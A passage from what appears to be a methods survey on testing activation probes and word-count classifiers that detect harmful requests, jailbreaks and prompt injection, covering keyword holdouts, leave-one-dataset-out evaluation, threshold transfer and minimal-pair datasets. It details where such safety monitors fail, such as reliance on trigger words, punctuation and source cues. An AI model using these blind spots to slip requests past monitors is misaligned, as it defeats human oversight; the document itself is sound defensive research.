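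All of the probes had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. So did a language model that the team had fine-tuned to classify conversations, so keyword sensitivity isn't limited to probes. The rating step may even have made the test easier. If the second model was also sensitive to certain keywords, it would have rejected some of the harmless prompts that a probe was most likely to misclassify. Having a person read a sample of the 320 rejected prompts would show how often this happened.

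### Dropping prompts with the strongest cue words

A keyword-holdout test drops some of the original prompts and leaves the rest unedited, which avoids the risk of producing strange text through editing. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor found the 50 single words most predictive for a TF-IDF classifier and removed every test prompt that contained any of them. They also built vocabulary-matched test sets, described below.

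The probes were trained on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B without any labels from the smaller model, so the scores reflect any performance lost in the transfer. The last task in the table uses an OpenAI content-moderation dataset.

| Task | Classifier | Ordinary test set | Keyword holdout | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
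| Jailbreaks | TF-IDF | 0.982 | Undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaks | Probe | 0.934 | Undefined | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |

On toxicity, the TF-IDF score fell by 0.15 in the keyword-holdout test, while the probe's rose slightly. The baseline's drop is unsurprising because the test discards prompts containing any of its 50 best words. The probe's score is more informative because the probe can still rank toxic prompts above harmless ones without those words, so it can't be a simple detector for them.

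The holdout test doesn't show that the probe avoids relying on trigger words when they are present. Removing every prompt that contains "kill" removes toxic threats, but also harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. These harmless prompts are the most likely to cause false alarms, so removing them can raise the probe's AUROC. A probe can therefore pass the holdout test and still fail on XSTest.

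The choice of 50 words is also arbitrary. TF-IDF still scored 0.751 on toxicity after the removal, so the remaining words were informative and a probe could be using them. But the baseline needed many labels to learn from those words, scoring 0.508 on the same holdout set with 25 labelled examples and 0.668 with 500. Repeating the test with the top 10, 50 and 200 words removed would show whether the probe's score stays high as the baseline's approaches 0.5.

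The holdout test couldn't be scored on jailbreaks. Every jailbreak in the test set, which comes from a collection of chatbot prompts called ToxicChat, contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing the prompts with those words left no positive examples. Lee and Kondor conclude that a small, distinctive vocabulary characterises almost all of the jailbreaks, and a TF-IDF score of 0.982 supports this.

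But the empty test set is weaker evidence than it looks, because long prompts are likely to contain at least one word from any list of 50. If each word had an independent 5% chance of appearing in a long prompt, whatever the prompt's label, 92% of long prompts would contain at least one. Reporting how many benign prompts the holdout removed, especially those about as long as the harmful ones, would show how distinctive the words are. Even when some positives remain, there may be too few for a precise estimate. The probe's score of 0.907 on the moderation task, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.0.

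### Matching the classes on vocabulary

A matched test set contains the trigger words, but they don't help predict the label. Lee and Kondor chose equal numbers of positive and negative prompts with similar vocabularies. Ideally, the prompts form minimal pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label.

The word-count baseline's score shows how well the matching worked. It would be about 0.5 if both classes used each word equally often. It was between 0.706 and 0.831 on Lee and Kondor's matched sets, so the classes still differed substantially in vocabulary, although Lee and Kondor describe the matching as removing lexical shortcuts entirely.

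On toxicity, the probe beat the baseline by 0.05 on the ordinary test set and by 0.15 on the matched one, which suggests that it uses more than the obvious vocabulary. On jailbreaks, the baseline beat the probe by about 0.05 on both sets, so matching provided no evidence that the jailbreak probe uses anything beyond words. A probe trained directly on the smaller model might have done better.

The toxicity probe's AUROC also fell, from 0.951 to 0.852. Some of this drop may come from the matched prompts being harder rather than from the probe relying on vocabulary. The benign prompts have to resemble toxic ones, so they are likely to include heated arguments or quoted insults, which people would also find hard to label. Comparing the probe with a person or a strong language model on the same prompts would be fairer than comparing it with its own score on the ordinary test set.

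*The Illusion of Intent* also tests probes on benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The abstract reports that this exposed further weaknesses in standard probes but gives no scores. Scores from more tightly controlled tests have to come from related tasks.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models represent what a user wants from a reply, for example an evaluation or mere recognition. In one design, which holds the surface text constant, a word-count classifier scored 0.48, which is chance, while the activation probe scored close to the maximum. The probe read a token from a passage that was identical in both versions, so any difference in that token's activations had to come from the model's processing of the earlier text. The probe might have merely detected whether the user had given an explicit instruction, such as to be blunt, but it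 did about as well in a second design where both versions contained an instruction. A harmful-request dataset on which the word-count baseline also scored 0.48 would give much clearer evidence about harm than any of the matched sets above.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests a probe on queries whose wording points to the wrong answer. The probe, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, predicts which capabilities a request calls for along three dimensions, and a prediction counts only if all three are right. On the ordinary test, the probe got 94.0% right and a word-count baseline got 83.3%. On the 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe got 60.5%, the word-count baseline got 38.6%, and a classifier on sentence embeddings got 37.3%.

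The probe's lead over the word-count baseline doubled, from 11 to 22 percentage points, but the probe also lost a third of its correct answers. The paper reports both figures, as any report of such a test should, because the lead alone would make the probe look more robust than it is and the drop in correct answers alone would hide how much it detects beyond the words.

### When a single token can decide the score

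Most of the probes so far give one score to a whole prompt. A probe that monitors a long conversation as the model writes it has to score every token and combine the scores, and the rule for combining them can make the probe rely more on keywords. He et al. studied this in conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where legitimate researchers use much the same vocabulary as attackers. They argue that more benign training data won't fix the problem on its own, because an earlier probe trained on plenty of benign scientific text still gave false alarms.

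That earlier design averages the token scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens. If $\bar z_t$ is the average score of the window ending at token $t$, training weights each window by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

Suppose a conversation has 100 windows, and every token scores 0 except one, which scores 48. The 16 windows that contain that token average 3, and the other 84 average 0. Those 16 windows get 79% of the total weight. In a harmful training conversation, most of the training signal therefore comes from whatever phrase already scores highest, and little comes from the less obvious evidence around it.

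He and colleagues replaced this with the average of the $K$ highest-scoring windows, with $K=8$:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t.$$

They describe this as requiring several windows to support a prediction. The rule does spread learning evenly over eight windows, but the windows overlap, so one token can supply all of that support. In the example above, the top eight windows all contain the same token, and the conversation scores 3, the same as its highest window alone.

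They also added a penalty on the variation in window scores, which discourages isolated spikes more directly. They applied it only to benign conversations, because a harmful one may contain evidence in several separate places. Applying it to harmful conversations too lowered performance slightly.

They compared designs using log-space AUROC, which is roughly the average share of harmful conversations caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with low rates counting more than in ordinary AUROC. Random scoring would get about 0.02. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the old rule scored 0.654, the new averaging rule 0.788, and the averaging rule with the penalty 0.822. The gain is large, but part of it may reflect tuning, since the team compared values of $K$ on the same test sets. On the chemistry tests the scores, in the same order, were 0.789, 0.810 and 0.817, and these differences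 were about as large as the variation between training runs.

A probe can score better overall without relying less on vocabulary. The chemistry tests allow a more direct check, because the team compared the same harmful conversations with two benign sets drawn from real chatbot use, one of chemistry questions and one of questions on other subjects. If a probe responds to chemical vocabulary, it should be worse at telling the harmful conversations from the chemistry questions than from the others.

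| Model | Rule | Against chemistry questions | Against other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Old | 0.639 | 0.837 | 0.198 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New, with penalty | 0.680 | 0.876 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-8B | Old | 0.617 | 0.805 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-8B | New, with penalty | 0.699 | 0.868 | 0.169 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Old | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.162 |
| Gemma-2-9B | New, with penalty | 0.768 | 0.891 | 0.123 |

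The new rule did better against both sets on every model, but the gap between the two sets barely changed on Llama and shrank by about a quarter on Gemma. Most of the penalty for talking about chemistry remains, so the new rule seems to improve the detector without making it much less sensitive to subject. On the 448 innocent keyword prompts, it improved AUROC over the old rule by only 0.015 on Llama and 0.027 on Qwen.

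The old probe flagged a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola", while the new one didn't. But most of the probes flagged players of *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, who asked how to progress. Nearly everything in such a conversation is about infecting people, so the evidence is spread throughout it, and averaging over more windows can't distinguish a game from a real plan.

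## Evaluating on datasets the classifier has not seen

Swapping trigger words or matching vocabularies tests for cues the researcher already suspects. Testing on a dataset that supplied no training examples can also expose unsuspected cues, because the new dataset has its own authors, templates and formatting.

### Why a random split rewards shortcuts

Most published probe scores come from a random split, which puts prompts from every source into both the training set and the test set. Any quirk of a source that helps the probe classify the training prompts then helps just as much on the test prompts. This raises the test score most when a source contains only one class, because the probe can then classify a prompt correctly just by recognising its source.

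In Fomin's benchmark, 11 of the 17 sources are entirely malicious or entirely benign, and they supply 61% of the 105,034 prompts. A classifier given each prompt's source but not its text could use the source's share of malicious prompts as its score. Based on the published counts, its AUROC would be 0.974. Predicting each source's majority label would be right about 90% of the time.

### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

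In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains on every source but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each source has had its turn. With sources $D_1,\dots,D_K$ making up the collection $\mathcal{D}$, the score for source $i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right),$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on everything except $D_i$. The probe and the word-count baseline should go through the same rounds:

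1. Merge sources that are really one, and delete prompts that occur in several sources. Fomin merged Gandalf, a small set of attempts to extract a password, into Mosscap, a large set with the same system prompt. He also found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across sources, all of them benign.
2. Leave out one source. Rebuild the baseline's vocabulary and the probe's scaling from the others.
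3. Choose the penalty and the probe's layer from the remaining sources only, by leaving out each of them in turn. These are the grouped folds described earlier, with whole sources as the groups.
4. Score the left-out source with both classifiers, then go on to the next.

The third step is easy to skip. For most of his models, Fomin picked the layer that did best on the left-out sources, which biases those scores slightly upward.

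### Pooled and per-dataset scores

AUROC compares harmful prompts with benign ones, so it can't be computed for a source with only one class. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran the procedure on 29 sources, but only seven had both classes. An average of the per-source AUROCs therefore leaves out the other 22.

The alternative is to pool the scores of all the left-out prompts and compute one AUROC. But each source's scores come from a differently trained classifier, and one classifier may give higher scores overall. Suppose one source has a harmful prompt that scores 0.9 and a benign prompt that scores 0.6, and another has a harmful prompt that scores 0.5 and a benign prompt that scores 0.1. The ranking is perfect within each source, yet the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the second harmful prompt scores below the first benign one.

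Which probe looks better can depend on whether AUROC is averaged within sources or computed on the pooled data. In tests by David and colleagues, a small neural network probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within sources and 0.747 pooled over the same sources. A linear probe had 0.814 within sources and 0.796 pooled.

Pooling datasets can also inflate a classifier's score, since telling AdvBench from Dolly is easier than telling apart harmful and benign prompts from the same collection. It is best to report the result for every source and treat any average as a summary.

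### The gap in Fomin's benchmark

Fomin trained logistic regression probes on activations from the last token of the user's message. He scored them by five-fold cross-validation, which mixes the sources, and then by holding out one source at a time. The AUROCs are pooled.

| Model | Cross-validation | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
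| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The reported gaps range from 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. On Llama, the share of harmful–benign pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase.

Some sources come with an official test set, which allows a closer comparison. For each of these sources, the table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the test prompts when the source was in the training data, and its accuracy on the source when it was left out.

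| Source | Malicious prompts | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

Jayavibhav, a set of prompt injections and harmless prompts, has equal numbers of each, so 69.1% accuracy is not far above guessing. Single-class sources can't explain the drop, because accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points across five sources that contain both classes.

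A drop can also have causes other than shortcuts. The probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench's prompts when HarmBench was left out of training. Fomin used all 400 text behaviours, including the half that aren't plain, self-contained requests. A probe that has seen few prompts like those could miss them without relying on any shortcut. Pooling may also account for part of the AUROC gap.

### Features that depend on one dataset

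Fomin also trained a classifier to predict which of 18 sources each prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. On raw activations it was 89.1%, and guessing would give 5.6%. A classifier can therefore easily extract the information needed for the shortcut, though this alone doesn't show that a harmfulness probe uses it.

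To see which features the probe's decision depends on, he compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight after leaving out source $i$, $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio over all sources:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and at least 1.8 whichever source is missing, its retention is at least 0.9. If the weight falls to 0.06 without Jayavibhav, the feature's retention is 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depended on that one source. Fomin found a feature with a retention of 0.03. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating harm to indicating safety, or the reverse, when a source was removed.

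He called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The Llama count would be 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as active on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so comparing the two classes would not have exposed them as shortcuts.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature causes the gap, because logistic regression can shift weight between related features when the training data change. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, the average AUROC within sources fell from 0.867 to 0.866. He concludes that other features made up for the missing ones, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

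The formula works equally well on the weights of a word-count classifier, where the results are easier to interpret. A low value would identify words like "imagine" in the WildJailbreak example, which the classifier associates with harm only because of one source.

### Standard corrections

Fomin tried seven standard machine learning methods for making classifiers work on data from new sources, using Llama for six and Gemma for one.

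| Correction | Change on left-out sources (points) |
|---|---|
| Learn features from which a second classifier can't name the source | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give each source weight in inverse proportion to its size | −1.0 |
| Do the same with the square root of its size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
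| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None comes close to closing the gap. He didn't tune them exhaustively, so a better setting may exist.

The most informative failure is deleting the directions that identify the source. Deleting 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the source directions must also carry information about harm. About 9% of the probe's weight vector lay within the source directions, against 0.4% for random ones. Deleting the source directions had large effects on single sources, with a gain of 21.4 points on a set of emails containing injected instructions and a loss of 34.4 on a set of injections in tool outputs.

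Fomin reads this as a partial overlap between the signals for source and for safety. The benchmark's design makes some overlap almost inevitable, whatever the model represents, because 11 sources each contain only one class. A direction that separates harmful from benign prompts therefore also helps to identify the source.

### Near-zero accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with more alarming results. They trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, either questions from BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, a set of questions that chatbots should refuse. They tested the probes on three datasets they hadn't been trained on. The ranges cover seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

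| Harmful training set | Accuracy on training sources | Dolly (all benign) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

An accuracy of 0% on an all-harmful set means only that every score fell below the threshold. The probe might still score every harmful prompt above every benign one if its scores on the new dataset are lower overall.

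The Dolly column allows a rough check. Suppose a probe flags a share $t$ of harmful prompts and a share $f$ of benign ones. A harmful prompt above the threshold always outranks a benign prompt below it, and a harmful prompt below the threshold never outranks a benign prompt above it. So

$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1-f(1-t).$$

The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTails caught 41.7% of AdvBench and wrongly flagged 14.0% of Dolly, so its AUROC on those two sets is between 0.36 and 0.92. If the scores on each set are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC is about 0.73, which is poor but much better than the 41.7% detection rate suggests.

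In other cases, moving the threshold can't fix the probe because its ranking is reversed. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 1.2% of AdvBench and 10.2% of Dolly. Under the same assumption, its AUROC is about 0.24, so it mostly ranked the harmful prompts below the benign ones. In 14 of the 28 combinations of model, training set and harmful test set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's.

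Sentence form might explain the reversal. Both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, and Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful would label AdvBench's commands harmless and some of Dolly's questions harmful. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, though a word-count baseline on the same unseen datasets would have helped.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

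Other studies also found that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. For example, the threshold that Tsatsos set on XSTest caught few of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. In Fomin's benchmark, the best threshold for a left-out source ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. At the usual threshold of 0.5, all five probe designs in David and colleagues' study flagged at least 97% of a benign set of conversations about using software tools.

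David and colleagues defend the fixed threshold because it measures how a probe would do on new data if no one could adjust the threshold. That is the right measure for an operator who can't collect local examples, but someone asking what a model represents needs to measure how well the probe ranks examples.

Operators can often do better by setting the threshold on suitable benign prompts, which are easy to collect. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals. Thresholds set on Dolly caused too many false alarms on real users' prompts, while thresholds set on one collection of real conversations carried over better to another. Even then, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, the detectors caught less than 20% of the prompts in several kinds of attack for which their AUROC was at least 0.85. If the scores followed bell curves, the expected share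 would be about 43%.

A better threshold does not fix every failure. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried every threshold for three text classifiers that detect prompt injection, including logistic regression on TF-IDF. No threshold gave any of them both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and false alarms on at most 10% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The TF-IDF classifier's lowest false alarm rate while meeting the F1 target was 24%.

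Word-count classifiers also rank prompts worse on new sources. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features of prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set of prompt injections. This classifier's AUROC was 0.896 on new prompts from those sources and 0.673 on HarmBench paired with Alpaca. The AUROC of a classifier on sentence embeddings fell less, from 0.933 to 0.828, so that classifier is the harder baseline to beat on unseen datasets too.

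### A shared benign set

*Prompted to Discriminate* handles single-class sources by ranking every dataset's harmful prompts against the same pool of benign ones. This gives a threshold-independent AUROC for each of the nine datasets with harmful prompts. The table lists its AUROCs for a plain linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B beside the share of harmful prompts that Fomin's probe caught on the same model at a threshold of 0.5. The two studies trained their probes on somewhat different collections.

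| Left-out dataset (all harmful) | Caught at threshold 0.5 | AUROC against shared benign set | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 0.983 | 77.7% |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 0.809 | 24.2% |
| Yanismiraoui (multilingual jailbreaks) | 55.8% | 0.892 | 15.9% |
| Mosscap | 79.4% | 0.828 | 4.9% |

The classifier's AUROCs on Mosscap and HarmBench are nearly equal. Mosscap is much harder than HarmBench at a strict false positive rate, although the fixed threshold makes it look much easier.

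The study mainly tested the effect of adding a short instruction after the user's prompt and reading the probe at the end of that instruction. Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. AUROC rose in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the Llama probe's AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

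Asking for a meaningless label, "A" or "B", did almost as well on AUROC, raising it by 3.6 points on Llama. An unrelated fact about the ocean had no effect on Llama's AUROC. Naming the real classes helped mainly at strict thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate, it raised the share of harmful prompts caught on Llama by about 20 points, while the meaningless labels lowered it by 8 points.

Even with the shared pool, the harmful and benign prompts in a comparison can be scored by different probes, because each prompt is scored by a probe that wasn't trained on its source. These probes can have different score levels, so the paper relies more on the changes between suffixes than on the AUROCs themselves. A cleaner design would leave out one harmful and one benign source together and score both with the same probe, but it would need many more training runs.

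### Shortcuts that every source shares

Leaving out a dataset exposes only the cues that the other datasets lack. Suppose every harmful dataset is full of blunt words like "steal", and every benign one consists of ordinary instructions. A probe that detects "steal" will do well whichever dataset is left out. The retention formula will also miss the word, because removing any one dataset barely changes the word's weight and its retention stays near 1.

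Harmful-request datasets are likely to share cues in this way, since several borrow from AdvBench or imitate it. Fomin found that AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in the model's activations. When he left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. He warns that the method understates the real gap when the sources were built in similar ways. When several datasets are of the same kind, it is worth also testing with all of them left out.

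The test on benign data has the same weakness. Fomin's probe labelled 99.6% of Dolly correctly when Dolly was left out of training. But the training data included other sets of ordinary instructions, so the result doesn't show how the probe would treat a harmless question about killing weeds.

Running the word-count baseline through the same folds gives a partial check. If the baseline also does well on a left-out source, the sources share vocabulary, and the probe's success there is weak evidence that it detects harm. One of Akinrele and Gowda's tests combined attacks from one unseen collection with harmless prompts from another that were full of words typical of attacks. TF-IDF scored 0.923, higher than on its own training sources, and beat the larger neural classifiers on a score that weighs both classes equally. They suspect this was possible because some phrases in the test set gave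 away the label.

A low baseline score doesn't rule out a shared shortcut, because datasets can have more than vocabulary in common. If language models wrote most of the harmful prompts and people wrote most of the benign ones, a probe could learn to detect machine-written text, which word counts may capture poorly. Holding out more datasets of the same kind wouldn't reveal this shortcut. Detecting it requires a test set built differently, such as one where the same writers produced both classes.

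## Removing wording shortcuts from a dataset

The training-time corrections that Fomin tried barely helped, so the prompts themselves have to be fixed. The remedies range from an hour of scripting to writing half a million new prompt pairs. It makes sense to start with the easiest, rerun the word-count baselines after each step and stop when their scores are low enough. Otherwise a team could spend time on carefully written prompts and still have harmful and harmless ones that differ in their final punctuation.

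| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise punctuation and format | Final marks, layout, source headers | An hour of scripting; prompts look less natural |
| Remove near-duplicates | Repeated templates | Fewer prompts |
| Draw both classes from the same sources and subjects | House style, topic words | Few datasets qualify |
| Adversarial filtering | Cues that one weak classifier uses | Most of the data |
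| Minimal pairs | Everything that the two prompts share | Writing and checking new prompts |
| Contrastive training | Reliance on whatever the pairs share | Needs minimal pairs first |

### Normalising punctuation and format

The simplest repair is to run every prompt, harmful or benign, through the same clean-up function. At a minimum, the function should remove final punctuation, as Llorente-Saguer does. A fuller version would also standardise quotation marks, spacing and line breaks, and delete headers that identify a source, such as the address lines of an email. Alpaca instructions that refer to a separate passage need that passage restored, or they need to be removed from the dataset.

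Stripping punctuation from the training prompts creates a mismatch if real users punctuate their requests. A probe that reads the last token will have trained on prompts that end in a word, but in use it will often read a question mark. Cleaning the incoming requests too would mean running the model a second time, which would remove the probe's advantage of needing little extra compute.

Balancing punctuation across the two classes removes it as a shortcut without editing any prompts. If 50 of 500 harmful prompts end in a question mark, one can draw 50 benign prompts that do and 450 that don't. The mark is then equally common in both classes, so it has an AUROC of 0.5 on its own. The same method can balance questions and commands, which still differ after punctuation is stripped. Balancing several features jointly needs a large benign pool, because five yes-or-no features have up to 32 combinations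 to match.

### Removing near-duplicates

The audit's clusters of similar prompts can also be used to remove shortcuts, by keeping one prompt from each cluster. That prompt should be chosen at random, because keeping the shortest prompt of each harmful cluster, for example, could make length a new cue.

Removing near-duplicates would shrink AdvBench considerably. By Golchin and Wetter's measure, about 463 of its 520 prompts have at least one close match at a similarity threshold of 0.85. These prompts form at most 231 clusters, so keeping one prompt from each, along with the unmatched prompts, would leave fewer than 300. At a threshold of 0.95, at most about 400 would remain.

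Clustering has to be done within each class, because a search across the whole dataset would pair "How do I steal a car" with "How do I wash a car" and delete one of them. Such pairs are among the most useful prompts a dataset can have.

Newly written prompts need the same check. Among the request pairs that Wu and Wei generated for the prompt-injection dataset described below, 1,184 harmful and 1,694 harmless requests occurred more than once. They rejected any training pair that contained a request from the held-out data. This rule removed only one pair, but it takes almost no effort to apply.

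Removing duplicates makes the test harder and its error bars more accurate, but it doesn't remove trigger words. If every harmful prompt mentions a crime, each in a different way, the baseline can still score close to 1.0.

### Drawing both classes from the same sources and subjects

If the harmful and benign prompts come from the same collection, a classifier can't predict the label by recognising the source. ToxicChat, XSTest and JailbreakBench all contain both classes. The next step is to group the prompts by topic, for example by clustering sentence embeddings, and draw equal numbers of each class from every topic. If a topic has 300 harmful prompts and 20 benign ones, one can keep 20 of each or find more benign prompts. Topics with only one class have to be removed.

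This removes topic words such as "credit card" as a cue, but not words like "steal" that suggest wrongdoing. If a moderation tool assigned the labels, they may still depend on alarming words.

Wu and Wei take the idea further in a dataset about policy violations. They include the same content twice, once with a rule that it breaks and once with a rule from the same list that it doesn't. For example, a reply that gives out someone's credit card details appears once with a privacy rule and once with a rule about violence. A classifier therefore can't predict the label from the content's words alone.

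The rules themselves might help predict the label. If 60% of the content breaks a particular rule, that rule can be the unbroken one for only the other 40%, so its name alone would be some evidence of a violation. Running the baseline on the rule text alone would show how strong that evidence is. The dataset also measures whether content breaks a stated rule, which is slightly different from whether a request is harmful in general.

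### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering uses the word-count baseline to decide which prompts to keep. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, applied it to 161,430 prompts that WildJailbreak labels harmful. They compared these with WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, which put jailbreak-style framing around an acceptable request. Each round has three steps:

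1. Divide the prompts into five parts. Train logistic regression on TF-IDF features of four parts and score the fifth, until every prompt has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.
2. Keep the half of the harmful prompts that the classifier separates least well from the benign ones.
3. Refit the classifier to the survivors and repeat.

Scoring only unseen prompts matters because a classifier with a large vocabulary can nearly memorise its training prompts, making them all look easy to classify.

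Zhang and colleagues drew three batches this way and used clustering to remove near-duplicates, which left 15,000 prompts. Three language models then judged whether each request was feasible, and the team kept the 13,527 that at least two of them accepted, or 8% of the starting pool. The computation is trivial, but the method discards so many prompts that it only suits very large collections. Five rounds of halving would leave about 5,000 of 161,430 prompts, and only 16 of AdvBench's 520.

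Halving can also overshoot. Suppose "kill" occurs in 60 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 benign ones, and the classifier relies on that word alone.

| Stage | Harmful prompts with "kill" | Benign prompts with "kill" | Best AUROC from "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.70 |
| After one round | 10 of 50 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| After two rounds | 0 of 25 | 20 of 100 | 0.60 |

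After the second round, "kill" has become a cue for the benign class, so it is better to refit the baseline after each round and stop when its score is close to 0.5 than to choose the number of rounds in advance.

A filtered dataset is also hard only for the kind of classifier that filtered it. Prompts that defeat a TF-IDF classifier may still differ in length, punctuation or spelling patterns. The description of Zhang and colleagues' filter gives no scores on the final pool for baselines that use these features. The filter also inflates the margin over the word-count baseline. It selects prompts on which word counts fail, so almost any other classifier will look better by comparison. Anyone who reports a margin on filtered data should report it on the unfiltered data too.

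Mislabelled prompts are a more serious risk. A harmless prompt labelled harmful tends to survive filtering because it looks benign to the classifier. Suppose 200 of 10,000 harmful prompts are really harmless, and 90% of those 200 survive each round. If 1,250 prompts remain after three rounds, about 146 of them are harmless, and the error rate has risen from 2% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues state that their labels come from WildJailbreak and that they didn't judge each prompt for harm. Their feasibility check tests whether someone could carry out the request, not whether the request is harmful. A person could roughly estimate the error rate by labelling 100 of the remaining prompts.

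The harmful prompts that remain after filtering are also unrepresentative by design, because they have the least harmful vocabulary. This makes them useful in a stress test, but training on them could teach a probe to undervalue words that are good evidence of harm in real requests. Filtering doesn't guarantee a robust probe either. The high-stakes probe overreacted to "emergency" even though its builders had removed training examples that word counts could predict.

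### Writing minimal pairs

One can write prompts without shortcuts instead of searching for them. Wu and Wei built 522,671 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. They collected 183,660 distinct requests from 31 public sources, including AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails. Claude then rewrote each request as a real person might type it, without announcing the crime, and wrote a harmless twin that kept the form and as many of the words as possible. For example, "How can I make some counterfeit money?" became "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless twin has "stage money" in place of "twenty pound".

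Rewriting addresses trigger words, and the twin addresses subject and sentence form. But a person or language model that writes thousands of twins will develop habits of word choice. For each word, Wu and Wei therefore kept a running count of the pairs in which it appeared only on the harmful side, minus those in which it appeared only on the harmless side. When the difference reached 30 pairs, they listed the word for use on the other side of later pairs. Some later pairs used a listed word on both sides. For example, one harmful request is about holding a worker to a debt she can never pay off, and its twin is about helping her out of one.

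The ledger wasn't enough to correct the strongest habits, so after the writing was finished, the team edited about half of the one-sided pairs for six groups of words. The table shows the results for the two most lopsided words. Dividing a word's surplus by the number of pairs gives the difference between its frequencies in the two classes, which determines its AUROC.

| Word | Side with the surplus | Surplus pairs before editing | Surplus pairs after | AUROC of the word alone, before and after |
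|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | Harmful | 13,896 | 7,377 | 0.513, 0.507 |
| own | Harmless | 14,815 | 5,988 | 0.514, 0.506 |

Automatic checks rejected pairs whose harmful side used "steal", "hack", "illegal" or a few similar words, and pairs whose harmless side used phrases about evasion, such as "quietly" or "undetected". These checks make the harmful requests less obvious and the harmless ones safer, but they make it harder to balance the ledger. Because "quietly" can appear only in harmful requests, no later pair can offset it with a harmless use. Banning each word from both sides, or from neither, would avoid this.

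### How well the pairs resist word counts

Wu and Wei ran a TF-IDF baseline on both their own datasets and the older public ones, but they give the results for their own data only in a chart. For a related dataset of true and false statements, they report figures for two leftover cues. A classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about a person's given name and 0.61 on statements that one thing is a subclass of another. They attribute both results to spelling. A true given name, for example, often resembles part of the full name in the same sentence, so a classifier can often spot it without knowing the person.

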